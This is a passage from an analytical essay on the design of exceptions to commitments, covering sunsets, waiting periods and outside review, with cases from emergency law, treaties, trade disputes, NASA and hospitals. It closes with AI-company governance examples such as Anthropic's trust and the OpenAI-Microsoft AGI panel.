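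Money could also influence the founders. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which weakens the motive considerably. But each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the closing price on 20 November, the fifth that each founder kept would be worth over $4 billion.

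Even if nobody uses the override, trustees who expect the founders and employees to overrule them may avoid appointing directors whom the founders would oppose. But overruling the Trust, a body created to protect the public, would embarrass a company that advertises its concern for safety, and the founders would need to persuade many people to join them.

Some failsafe is reasonable, since a permanent board of trustees that nobody can correct would be dangerous too. But founders, employees and investors all tend to gain when the company grows, so they are likely to err in the same direction when deciding whether to loosen a costly restraint. Requiring a higher percentage of their votes cannot fix that. Requiring the consent of someone outside the company who has no stake in its growth would help more.

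## How long it lasts and how soon it starts: sunsets and waiting periods

A single vote can start an exception that runs for years. Drafters can limit how long it lasts with a sunset and delay its start with a waiting period.

### What a sunset changes

A sunset means that supporters of an exception must win a majority to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. This matters most when a legislature is divided or busy. The deadline also gives opponents bargaining power.

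Supporters can keep renewing an exception, however. If each yearly renewal passes with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, the exception lasts 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) years on average. The last column shows the effect of also limiting each exception to four years.

| Chance that each yearly renewal passes | Average length | Chance of passing ten renewals in a row | Average length with a four-year cap |
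|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 0.1% | 1.9 years |
| 75% | 4 years | 6% | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 35% | 3.4 years |
| 95% | 20 years | 60% | 3.7 years |
| 99% | 100 years | 90% | 3.9 years |

More frequent votes do less to limit how long an exception lasts if they become routine. An exception that faces a monthly renewal vote and passes 99 percent of the time lasts a little over eight years on average, compared with ten years for one that faces a yearly vote with a 90 percent chance of renewal. If the votes are five years apart and the chance is still 90 percent, the average is 50 years.

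An average renewal rate can also hide exceptions that last far longer than the rest. Suppose half of all exceptions have a 99 percent chance of being renewed each year and the other half have a 50 percent chance. About three-quarters are then renewed the first time. If every exception had that same chance each year, the average life would be about four years. The true average is 51 years, because the exceptions that are almost always renewed last so long. A cap on total length limits those, but it will sometimes end an exception that people still need.

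High renewal rates are likely for several reasons. A legislator who lets a security power lapse shortly before an attack will get the blame, while the people harmed by an unnecessary power may be few or unaware of it. The officials who use the power usually hold the evidence about whether it works. Some renewals, like those of US national emergencies, don't require a vote.

### Canada's five-year override

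A legislature needs no emergency to override Charter rights under section 33, Canada's "notwithstanding clause", so the time limit is one of the few restraints on its use. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the clause cover fundamental freedoms, such as religion and expression, only if each use expired after five years unless the legislature re-enacted it (Brosseau and Dodsworth, *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, 2024). The five-year limit was meant to give voters a general election in which to object before any renewal, according to The Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026). A legislature may renew an override any number of times (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019).

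The deadline seems to have worked in one case in Quebec. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the province's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French. Quebec responded with a law that kept outdoor signs in French only, and used section 33 to protect it. When the five years ran out in 1993, the province replaced the ban with a law that required only that French be "markedly predominant", and did not use the override again. Robert Bourassa was premier both times, so a change of government doesn't explain the reversal. He was also under pressure from a UN human rights committee, which had found earlier that year that the ban violated free expression.

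Since 1986, Quebec has used overrides to protect some of its pension laws from equality claims, because they favour former clergy who became teachers or let women retire earlier than men. Rousseau and Côté (2017), in *A Quebec Perspective of the Notwithstanding Clause*, found that the legislature had renewed these overrides every five years. In 2004 the responsible minister justified the measure partly by calling it "easier", and in 2014 another said that nobody had ever debated the renewals. The pensions may well be fair, but renewal had become routine, even though the deadline was meant to make legislators reconsider.

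Renewal was also straightforward for Quebec's far more controversial secularism law of 2019, known as Bill 21, which bars teachers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. In 2024 the government proposed renewing the law's override to preserve "social peace" (The Canadian Press, *Quebec cites ‘social peace’ to extend notwithstanding clause on secularism law*, 2024), and the legislature agreed.

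A government can also renew an override early. In May 2026 Quebec's premier, Christine Fréchette, planned to renew the override on the province's 2022 language law, according to CBC News' *Premier Fréchette to renew notwithstanding clause on Quebec's language law* (2026). The override had about a year left, and an election was due in October. If a legislature renews before an election, a new government that dislikes the override has to repeal it instead of letting it lapse. Drafters can prevent this by allowing renewal only in the last few months of the override's term.

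For some uses, five years is so long that the sunset hardly matters. In October 2025 Alberta used section 33 to order about 51,000 striking teachers back to work. The contract it imposed on them ends in August 2028, two years before the override expires. Ontario did something similar to education workers in 2022, but repealed the law within two weeks when unions threatened a much wider strike. Of a dozen uses proposed since 2018, this was the only one that public pressure reversed after it became law, and the reversal was not due to the sunset.

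On 27 November 2026, six of seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held that Quebec had validly used the override for Bill 21, according to the official summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). The court struck down only the ban on face coverings for members of the legislature, because section 33 does not apply to democratic rights. The federal government had argued that a temporary measure cannot affect rights indefinitely. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a valid override needs no prior court ruling and no "substantive justification", as quoted in CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). On that reasoning, a legislature doesn't have to justify a renewal either.

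The ruling left open whether judges may declare that a law violates the Charter while the override keeps it in force. Such a declaration would not stop the law, but voters asked to renew the override would know that a court had found a violation. By CBA National's count, the judges favoured allowing declarations by four to three. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, thinks the position is unclear, because only three judges would have issued one in this case and the court's summary lists them as partly dissenting. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, said she would have issued a declaration if she had not found the law invalid on other grounds. The court will hear a Saskatchewan case on the question in March 2027, and three of the judges hearing it have not yet given their views.

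### Temporary powers that became permanent

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency. Police could search homes and officials could put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, officials also used house arrest against climate activists before a UN conference in Paris.

A government can declare this kind of emergency on its own for only 12 days, after which parliament must extend it by law. Parliament extended it six times. The first extension passed the National Assembly by 551 votes to 6, and the second by 212 to 31, with fewer than half of the deputies voting. Later extensions covered the European football championship, the Tour de France and a presidential election. These were plausible targets, but a large country will always have more such events ahead.

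On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for another six months.

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. For example, police needed a judge's approval to search a home, and officials could confine a suspect to a municipality but not to a house. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent. The deadlines helped soften the powers, but legislators may also have accepted them more readily in 2017 because they were supposed to be temporary.

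In the United States, most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions followed a similar path. Sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new deadlines for the other two and for a related power from 2004, then extended all three several more times. Congress put some of the extensions in spending bills, so members could not vote against the surveillance without also voting against funding the military or keeping the government open.

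One of the remaining provisions, section 215, allowed the government to obtain business records for terrorism investigations. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that officials were using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute didn't permit this. The next deadline came weeks later, and supporters of a simple renewal could not get it through the Senate. The powers lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in a law that banned bulk collection.

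In March 2020 the provisions expired again, and this time the two houses failed to agree on a renewal. The government could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

In 2015 legislators knew how the government was using the power, which most of the public and many members of Congress had not known at earlier renewals. A sunset seems to work much better if the people voting on renewal first receive a report on every use of the exception, and if the vote covers only the renewal.

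### How often sunsets end anything

These cases are famous partly because the powers lasted, so they may exaggerate how often renewal succeeds. Systematic counts for emergency powers are scarce, and the closest large set of cases involves American state agencies. Starting with Colorado in 1976, 36 states passed laws that closed agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Legislatures kept most of the agencies they reviewed, and many of those they closed were minor. By 1990 about a dozen states had suspended or repealed the process, partly because the reviews took so much work. However, agencies have staff and clients who will lobby for their survival, which many emergency measures lack.

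Spain's experience with Covid-19 shows that repeated votes can put pressure on a government. The Spanish government may declare a "state of alarm" for 15 days, and the lower house must approve any extension. In March 2020 the first extension received 321 votes, with none against. The sixth, in June, received 177, just over half of the 350 seats. The government had to make concessions to smaller parties along the way, and it let the emergency end after the sixth extension.

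When infections rose again that autumn, the government obtained a single extension of six months. Spain's Constitutional Court later held the extension unconstitutional because it had deprived parliament of effective control over the emergency, but by then the six months were over. The government's preference for one long extension is fairly good evidence that the fortnightly votes had constrained it. It also suggests that a drafter should fix the maximum length of each renewal rather than leave it to the vote.

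### Waiting periods and treaty exits

A waiting period gives a temptation time to pass. It also gives other people time to object, offer a compromise or prepare for the departure.

Suppose that half of the remaining temptations to break a promise disappear every 30 days. After a 90-day wait, one in eight is left. But if genuine emergencies pass at the same rate, seven in eight of them will also be over before anyone can act. A waiting period filters reasons by how long they last, so it is most useful where good reasons for breaking the promise outlast bad ones.

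Treaties provide the longest record of such waits, since most allow withdrawal after a notice period. Helfer (2005) counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals across about 5,400 multilateral treaties since 1945, though states joined treaties far more often than they left them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Nobody else has to agree with its reasons, so the waiting period is the main obstacle to leaving.

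North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. American diplomats used the three months to negotiate. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it, and the following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. The deadline probably helped persuade both sides to negotiate, although North Korea may have given notice to get those talks.

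On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its notice to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argued that its withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Other states disputed this, and the parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty's drafters could have closed this gap with one sentence requiring a party that cancels or suspends its notice to restart the full notice period.

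The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required six months' notice of withdrawal and a similar statement of reasons. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. He didn't change his mind during the wait, and the United States left on schedule in June 2002. It broke ground for an interceptor site in Alaska two days later.

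However, Russia had half a year to adjust. In May the two countries signed a new treaty on strategic weapons, and the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by an older one. The delay mainly made the withdrawal more orderly, since the Bush administration had wanted missile defences for years and wasn't acting on an impulse that might fade during the wait.

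### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans antipersonnel landmines, and each party promises never to use them "under any circumstances". A party may withdraw by giving six months' notice and fully explaining its reasons. But if it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends.

This rule keeps states from leaving the treaty when the temptation to use mines is greatest. The earlier Geneva Conventions of 1949 likewise keep a state that withdraws during a war bound until peace is concluded, since a law of war would accomplish little if states could leave it when a war began.

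The Ottawa rule also gives a threatened state a reason to leave early. Suppose a government sees a 5 percent chance of invasion each year, would value mines at 100 during a war, and values treaty membership at 3 for each year of peace. If it can never leave during a war, staying means an expected loss of 5 a year, which is more than membership is worth, so it leaves now. If it could leave during a war after six months' notice, and would lose half the value of the mines to the delay, the expected loss would be 2.5 a year and it would stay.

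Five European countries near Russia left the mine ban treaty while they were at peace. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the fact that Russia had never joined the treaty. The treaty's wartime rule made waiting risky, because a country that is at war when its notice period ends can't leave until the war is over. But the five might have left in peacetime anyway, since mines are more useful if an army can stockpile them and train with them beforehand.

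Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 to 18, and no one in Lithuania's voted against it. These decisions had public debate, legislative approval and half a year's notice, which is roughly what the drafters of a waiting period hope for. The procedure forced the decisions into the open before a war, though people who think the ban should hold regardless will see the withdrawals as a failure of the treaty.

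Ukraine was already at war when President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty in June 2025, so the withdrawal could not take effect while the fighting continued. In July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

Ukraine could appeal to general treaty law, which allows a state to withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. It ratified the ban in 2005 and did not foresee a full-scale invasion by a neighbour that uses mines on a vast scale. Other parties replied that the treaty has a rule about withdrawal during armed conflict, so its parties plainly foresaw war. They also pointed to the treaty's words "under any circumstances". If a state at war could suspend the ban immediately, the rule against wartime withdrawal would have almost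 no effect.

A better argument for Ukraine comes from articles on treaties in wartime that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011. They would let a state suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its right of self-defence. But the same articles list treaties on the law of armed conflict among those that normally continue during a war, and the mine ban would seem to have little purpose if it didn't apply then. The objectors seem to have the better legal case, but it is much less clear that they could persuade a country under invasion to comply, or what they would do if it refused.

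### Acting first and confirming later

A waiting period protects against hasty decisions, but some emergencies, like the hypothetical attacks on hospitals, require immediate action. The usual solution is to let someone invoke the exception immediately but have it lapse after a short time unless another body confirms it. France's 12-day and Spain's 15-day limits follow this pattern, as does the first stage of Ackerman's escalator.

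Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last no more than three months. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent. The courts may review the declaration and every extension.

For Covid-19, the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the measures a month at a time without a vote in parliament. They lasted from March 2020 until April 2022. The government had a legitimate reason to prefer disaster law, which gives it fewer powers than a state of emergency. But a short provisional period doesn't constrain a government that can act for longer under another law.

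The party using the exception may also dispute whether the time limit applies. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to stop after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress authorises the operation. In 2011, American forces were still taking part in the air campaign in Libya when the 60 days ended, without Congress's authorisation. President Barack Obama's administration continued the operation, arguing that it no longer amounted to "hostilities" under the law. A clause is safer if the time limit starts from a visible event, such as the public notice of invocation, and if someone other than the party using the exception can declare that the time has run out.

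Repeated use is another danger. A manager who can suspend a rule for seven days without approval, and do so again on the eighth day, has a permanent exception. Banning further use without approval for the next 90 days would limit these suspensions to about 7 percent of the time. A second real emergency might occur during those 90 days, but the confirming body could still approve an exception in advance if its members can meet quickly. The provisional period should therefore be about as long as it takes to gather the members and show them the evidence, which is probably days for a committee and may be weeks for a parliament.

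Even a very short provisional period gives little protection if the action is irreversible. A government can release a detainee or let a closed restaurant reopen when its emergency powers lapse, but an army that scatters mines for two weeks may leave them in the ground for decades. One answer is to allow only reversible steps without confirmation and require prior approval for anything else. In the rare emergency that demands an irreversible step within hours, the only real safeguard is an independent approver who can be reached at any time.

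## Outside sign-off and review

An outside reviewer can examine an exception before anyone uses it, within days of its use, or years later. American surveillance law uses the first two. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise the wiretap immediately, but must inform a judge and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the wiretap must stop and the government generally can't use what it learned as evidence, so it loses much of what it gained by acting early.

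The court usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected 11. But in 2013 the presiding judge reported that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of applications over three months, and officials may hold back applications they expect to lose. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is deferential unless one also knows what the reviewer changed or deterred.

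| Timing | What the reviewer sees | What it can stop | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | A forecast, mostly written by whoever wants the exception | The action itself | It defers to the applicant's knowledge, or delays the response to a real emergency |
| Days or weeks after | Early results, and whether the emergency continues | Further use, and sometimes the benefit already gained | People have adapted to the exception, so ending it looks like the drastic step |
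| Years after | The fullest record, including papers that officials withheld at the time | Usually only the next use | The harm has happened and the people responsible have moved on |

At any of these times, a reviewer can come to serve the party it reviews, a problem known as capture. Capture is most likely when that party chooses or pays the reviewer, as AI developers may do for outside reviews of their risk reports.

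Late review can still deter abuse if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier worked example, the decision-maker privately gained 0.5 by departing from the promise. If a later review catches half of all abuses, and half of those responsible have left by then and escape punishment, the penalty must be 2, or four times the gain, to remove the temptation. Approval in advance needs no penalty, but the reviewer in that example had to block more than 84 percent of unjustified requests.

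### Suspending human rights

Human rights treaties rely mainly on review after the fact. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state derogate from some of its obligations in a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", as the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) explains. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires. The state must tell the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, what it is doing and why, but it doesn't need approval. The court examines the derogation only if someone brings a case, usually after trying the national courts.

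Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, has a similar test. It also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

The ICCPR and the European Convention on Human Rights never allow a state to suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment, though the European convention makes an exception to the right to life for deaths from lawful acts of war. Under the ICCPR, a state also cannot suspend freedom of thought and religion, recognition as a person before the law, or the ban on jailing people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract.

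These absolute limits make review much easier because judges don't have to decide how serious the emergency was. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland justified detention without trial. But it ruled that five interrogation techniques, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading treatment, which no emergency can excuse.

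The court defers much more to governments on whether an emergency exists, because it considers national authorities better placed to decide. In November 1988 it ruled that Britain had held terrorism suspects too long without bringing them before a judge. Britain kept the practice but derogated from that obligation the next month, and the court upheld the derogation in 1993.

The court looks harder at whether the measures fit the stated threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. According to EachOther, a British human rights website, the court accepted in *A v United Kingdom* (2009) that there was an emergency but found the measures disproportionate because they discriminated against foreign nationals. British suspects who posed a similar threat had stayed free. The judges could see this mismatch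 without second-guessing the intelligence services.

Britain's highest court had already reached the same conclusion in 2004, which led Parliament to replace the detention scheme, so the European ruling mostly confirmed that the national judges had been right. Some of the men had been detained for more than three years, and the European Court awarded none of them more than €3,900.

Armenia's government declared a 20-day state of emergency in 2008 after deadly clashes over an election, and stopped an opposition newspaper from publishing. The newspaper's publisher took the case to the European Court. The court's *Article 15* case list describes the issue as whether the protests amounted to the kind of emergency the article requires. The court held that they did not, but not until 2021.

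*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) studies derogations and states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. It argues that governments derogate to gain time from voters, courts and interest groups, and to signal to them that the restrictions are temporary and lawful. Democracies were the most likely to derogate. This makes sense if formal notice is worth giving mainly for governments that face independent courts and critical voters. An autocrat can suspend rights without telling anyone, so a count of derogations misses many of the worst emergencies.

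Derogations during Covid-19 did not follow the earlier pattern, according to *Pandemic Pass?*. Ten parties to the European convention derogated, but most of Western Europe did not, and neither did Hungary, whose government was ruling by decree. Failing to derogate isn't necessarily evasion, because the convention already permits some restrictions on movement and assembly to protect health. But without a derogation, outsiders have no formal notice of the emergency measures to examine.

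### National security in trade law

Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about how much of the clause "which it considers" covers. If it covers those conditions too, the clause is self-judging and a country can break almost any trade promise by citing security.

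Ukraine brought the first case in which a WTO panel had to decide whether it could review a country's use of the security exception in Article XXI. It challenged restrictions that Russia imposed in 2016 on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia did not defend the restrictions under the ordinary trade rules. It argued that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked Article XXI, a position close to that of the United States. According to the extracts in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), Ukraine replied that this would let the country using the exception decide the outcome of its own case.

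The panel's 2019 report divided the decision between the country and the judges. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) quotes its main steps:

- The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or an emergency, which includes armed conflict, heightened tension and general instability in or around a state.
- The country chooses its essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and describe them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give.
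- The measures must be at least plausible as protection for those interests.

The panel rejected Russia's argument about who decides, but ruled for Russia because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. The panel said it didn't matter which country was responsible. Contract law is stricter, since a party usually can't rely on an event it caused. Trade judges have good reason to avoid assigning blame for a war, but this lets an aggressor rely on an emergency it created. *Separating the Political from the Economic* found obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions and questioned whether the restrictions were plausible security measures.

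A claim can still fail the plausibility test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, and allowed measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel found no plausible link between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a pirate service that rebroadcast the broadcaster's channels.

In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries the military might need. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, reports that the security exception in Article XXI could not justify the tariffs. The United States lost because the panels did not accept that a worldwide glut of steel was an emergency in international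 relations.

The US trade representative's office replied that the country would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and would keep the tariffs (USTR, 2022). In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because of a US block on appointing judges. As *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* points out, this put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so an outside reviewer can do little to stop a losing party that can appeal to a body unable to hear the case.

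USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2023) makes the serious objection that the panels would let a country act only after hostilities had begun, when it is too late to deter or prepare for them. Some security measures do have to come early. But Norway and Turkey are American allies, and the same argument would cover almost any industry a government wanted to protect.

American officials have also suggested replacing review with compensation. A country hurt by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim to restore the balance of trade benefits without a ruling on whether the measure was justified. Like the arrangement that worked best in the earlier example, this would compensate the injured party without requiring anyone to judge the emergency.

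In March 2026 the United States proposed that each country decide for itself whether a measure is necessary under the WTO security exception and whether the required circumstances exist. A panel would only record that the country had invoked the exception. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that a similar proposal from December 2024 emphasised compensation, and asks whether the Trump administration still accepts it. Without compensation, there would be no outside review and no agreed consequence for invoking the exception. Policy Interns (2026) reports that little came of the WTO ministerial meeting where the United States sought this change. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone in insisting that the clause is wholly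 self-judging.

### Emergency borrowing

The European Union limits its members' deficits and debts, and its general escape clause relaxes the limits for all members in a severe downturn. The European Commission proposed using it on 20 March 2020, and finance ministers agreed three days later. So approval in advance can be quick when the emergency is obvious.

Ending the exception took much longer. In March 2021 the Commission said its main test would be whether output had returned to its late-2019 level. EU output had reached that level by the end of 2021. But in May 2022 the Commission recommended keeping the clause through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine, energy prices and disrupted supplies. These concerns were reasonable but differed from those that had justified the clause in 2020, and nothing bound the Commission to its own test.

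Since 2024 a single country has also been able to ask for an exception if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its finances. The Commission assesses the request and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides. In March 2025 the Commission invited all members to apply so that they could spend more on defence, up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year through 2028. The Council approved 15 applications that July and Germany's in October.

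More spending on defence may well have been right, but the review was weak because the Commission was assessing applications it had invited, and most of the governments on the Council were applicants. The timing also fitted an emergency clause poorly, since Russia had invaded Ukraine three years earlier and the need for larger armies will probably outlast 2028.

Germany's Constitutional Court had more independence and took a much stricter view of emergency borrowing. The constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit excluding the effects of the business cycle) to 0.35 percent of GDP. Parliament may exceed the limit in a natural disaster or another extraordinary emergency beyond the state's control. It did so for the pandemic in 2021, but €60 billion of the permitted borrowing was not needed. Early in 2022, a new government retroactively amended the 2021 budget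 to transfer this unused borrowing permission to a climate fund.

Opposition members of parliament sued, and on 15 November 2023 the court struck down the transfer. It gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself. Parliament had not adequately explained how the climate spending responded to the pandemic. Parliament could not store up emergency borrowing for later years. It had also amended the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

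The judges gave parliament some discretion over how to respond to a crisis, but said that this discretion shrinks as the crisis recedes. This is a useful standard for later reviewers, because relying on an older emergency requires a better explanation, and there has been more time to prepare one.

The ruling came 21 months after the transfer, but it could still stop much of the spending because the money had not been paid out. The government froze parts of its budget and, late in 2023, declared another emergency for that year. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the rule and to allow a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. After the court closed off an easy use of the exception, politicians had to change the rule openly, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

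### The Challenger waivers

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that NASA had known about O-ring damage for years.

After a flight in April 1985, engineers discovered that gas had burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, meaning that the shuttle should not fly until someone had fixed the problem or justified flying with it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's final flight. The damage that prompted the constraint was in a different joint from the one that failed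 on Challenger, but both joints relied on O-rings.

The top officials who decided on the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission found that no system required every level of management to consider them. Each waiver also seemed safer than the last because the previous flight had returned safely. That was poor evidence of safety, because even if each flight has a 10 percent chance of disaster, six in a row will still succeed 53 percent of the time.

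In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers largely followed NASA's procedures rather than secretly breaking them, but gradually came to treat the damage as normal, which she calls the normalization of deviance. If Vaughan is right, a reviewer who checked only whether each of Mulloy's waivers had its paperwork would probably have passed them all. The reviewer also needed to see how many waivers had come before, and to ask what would count as a reason to stop.

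NASA did have an outside opinion the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold, and the company at first advised against launching. After Marshall's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The Rogers Commission said they did this "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol knew more about the boosters than any other outsider, but it depended on NASA for business.

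### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospital computer systems restrict which patient records each employee can open. A rigid restriction could kill someone, so many systems let staff override it by giving a reason, and log the override for later review. In a 2006 paper, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied one month of these logs from a group of Norwegian hospitals. Staff had used the override to open more than half of roughly 99,000 patient records, and over 40 percent of the system's users had done so.

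Most of this was probably ordinary care. The normal permissions didn't keep up as patients moved between wards and doctors consulted colleagues. But Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could realistically find the misuse, because there were too many entries and staff often gave a stock or uninformative reason. At five minutes per entry, checking 100,000 uses a month would keep more than 50 auditors busy full-time.

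Random checks would do more to help the hospital detect misuse than to deter its staff. If 2 percent of uses are improper, an auditor who examines 200 of the 100,000 at random has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. But a given snooper has only a 1 in 500 chance of having an entry examined. The better remedy, which Røstad and Edsberg favoured, is to use the records to find routine needs that the permissions don't cover, and then change the permissions. The log would then contain fewer legitimate uses, so an auditor could examine the rest properly.

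### The panel that would have verified AGI

Microsoft's partnership with the AI developer OpenAI had an unusual exception. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reaching AGI would therefore release OpenAI from important obligations to Microsoft. OpenAI's own board was to decide when that had happened.

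The definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a press report that a 2023 agreement had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, though the parties could still dispute whether a system is "able to generate" that much.

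In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

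This arrangement required approval before use, and it addressed an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI could save a great deal of money by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from a refusal, so each had a reason to watch for a panel that favoured the other. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not have checked a case where OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, for example to avoid scrutiny.

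The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced an amended agreement. OpenAI (2026) says the revenue payments under it are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reports that the panel is gone and that OpenAI may never have to announce whether it has reached AGI.

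The panel existed to settle a commercial dispute between two companies, and they were free to abolish it once they had agreed on other payment terms. Anyone else who wanted an independent judgment on AGI had no say. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its models can do.

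## Exceptions triggered by a competitor's action

A competitor exception depends on what the AI developer's rivals do, so its conditions tend to be met when the promise is most inconvenient to keep.

One argument for the exception, based on marginal risk, is that restraint may achieve little once a rival's model offers the same dangerous capability. Another is that restraint may let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a company slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times (2026), *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*). In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that companies can take costly precautions only while they are ahead. He expects that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.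 The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

These arguments justify different departures from a commitment. If a rival's model has made a safeguard useless, a developer could drop that safeguard even if it isn't racing anyone. The worry about losing the lead applies only to safeguards that take time or money, and it depends on a forecast. A developer with that worry could keep training new models at full speed and still refuse to release them without protection.

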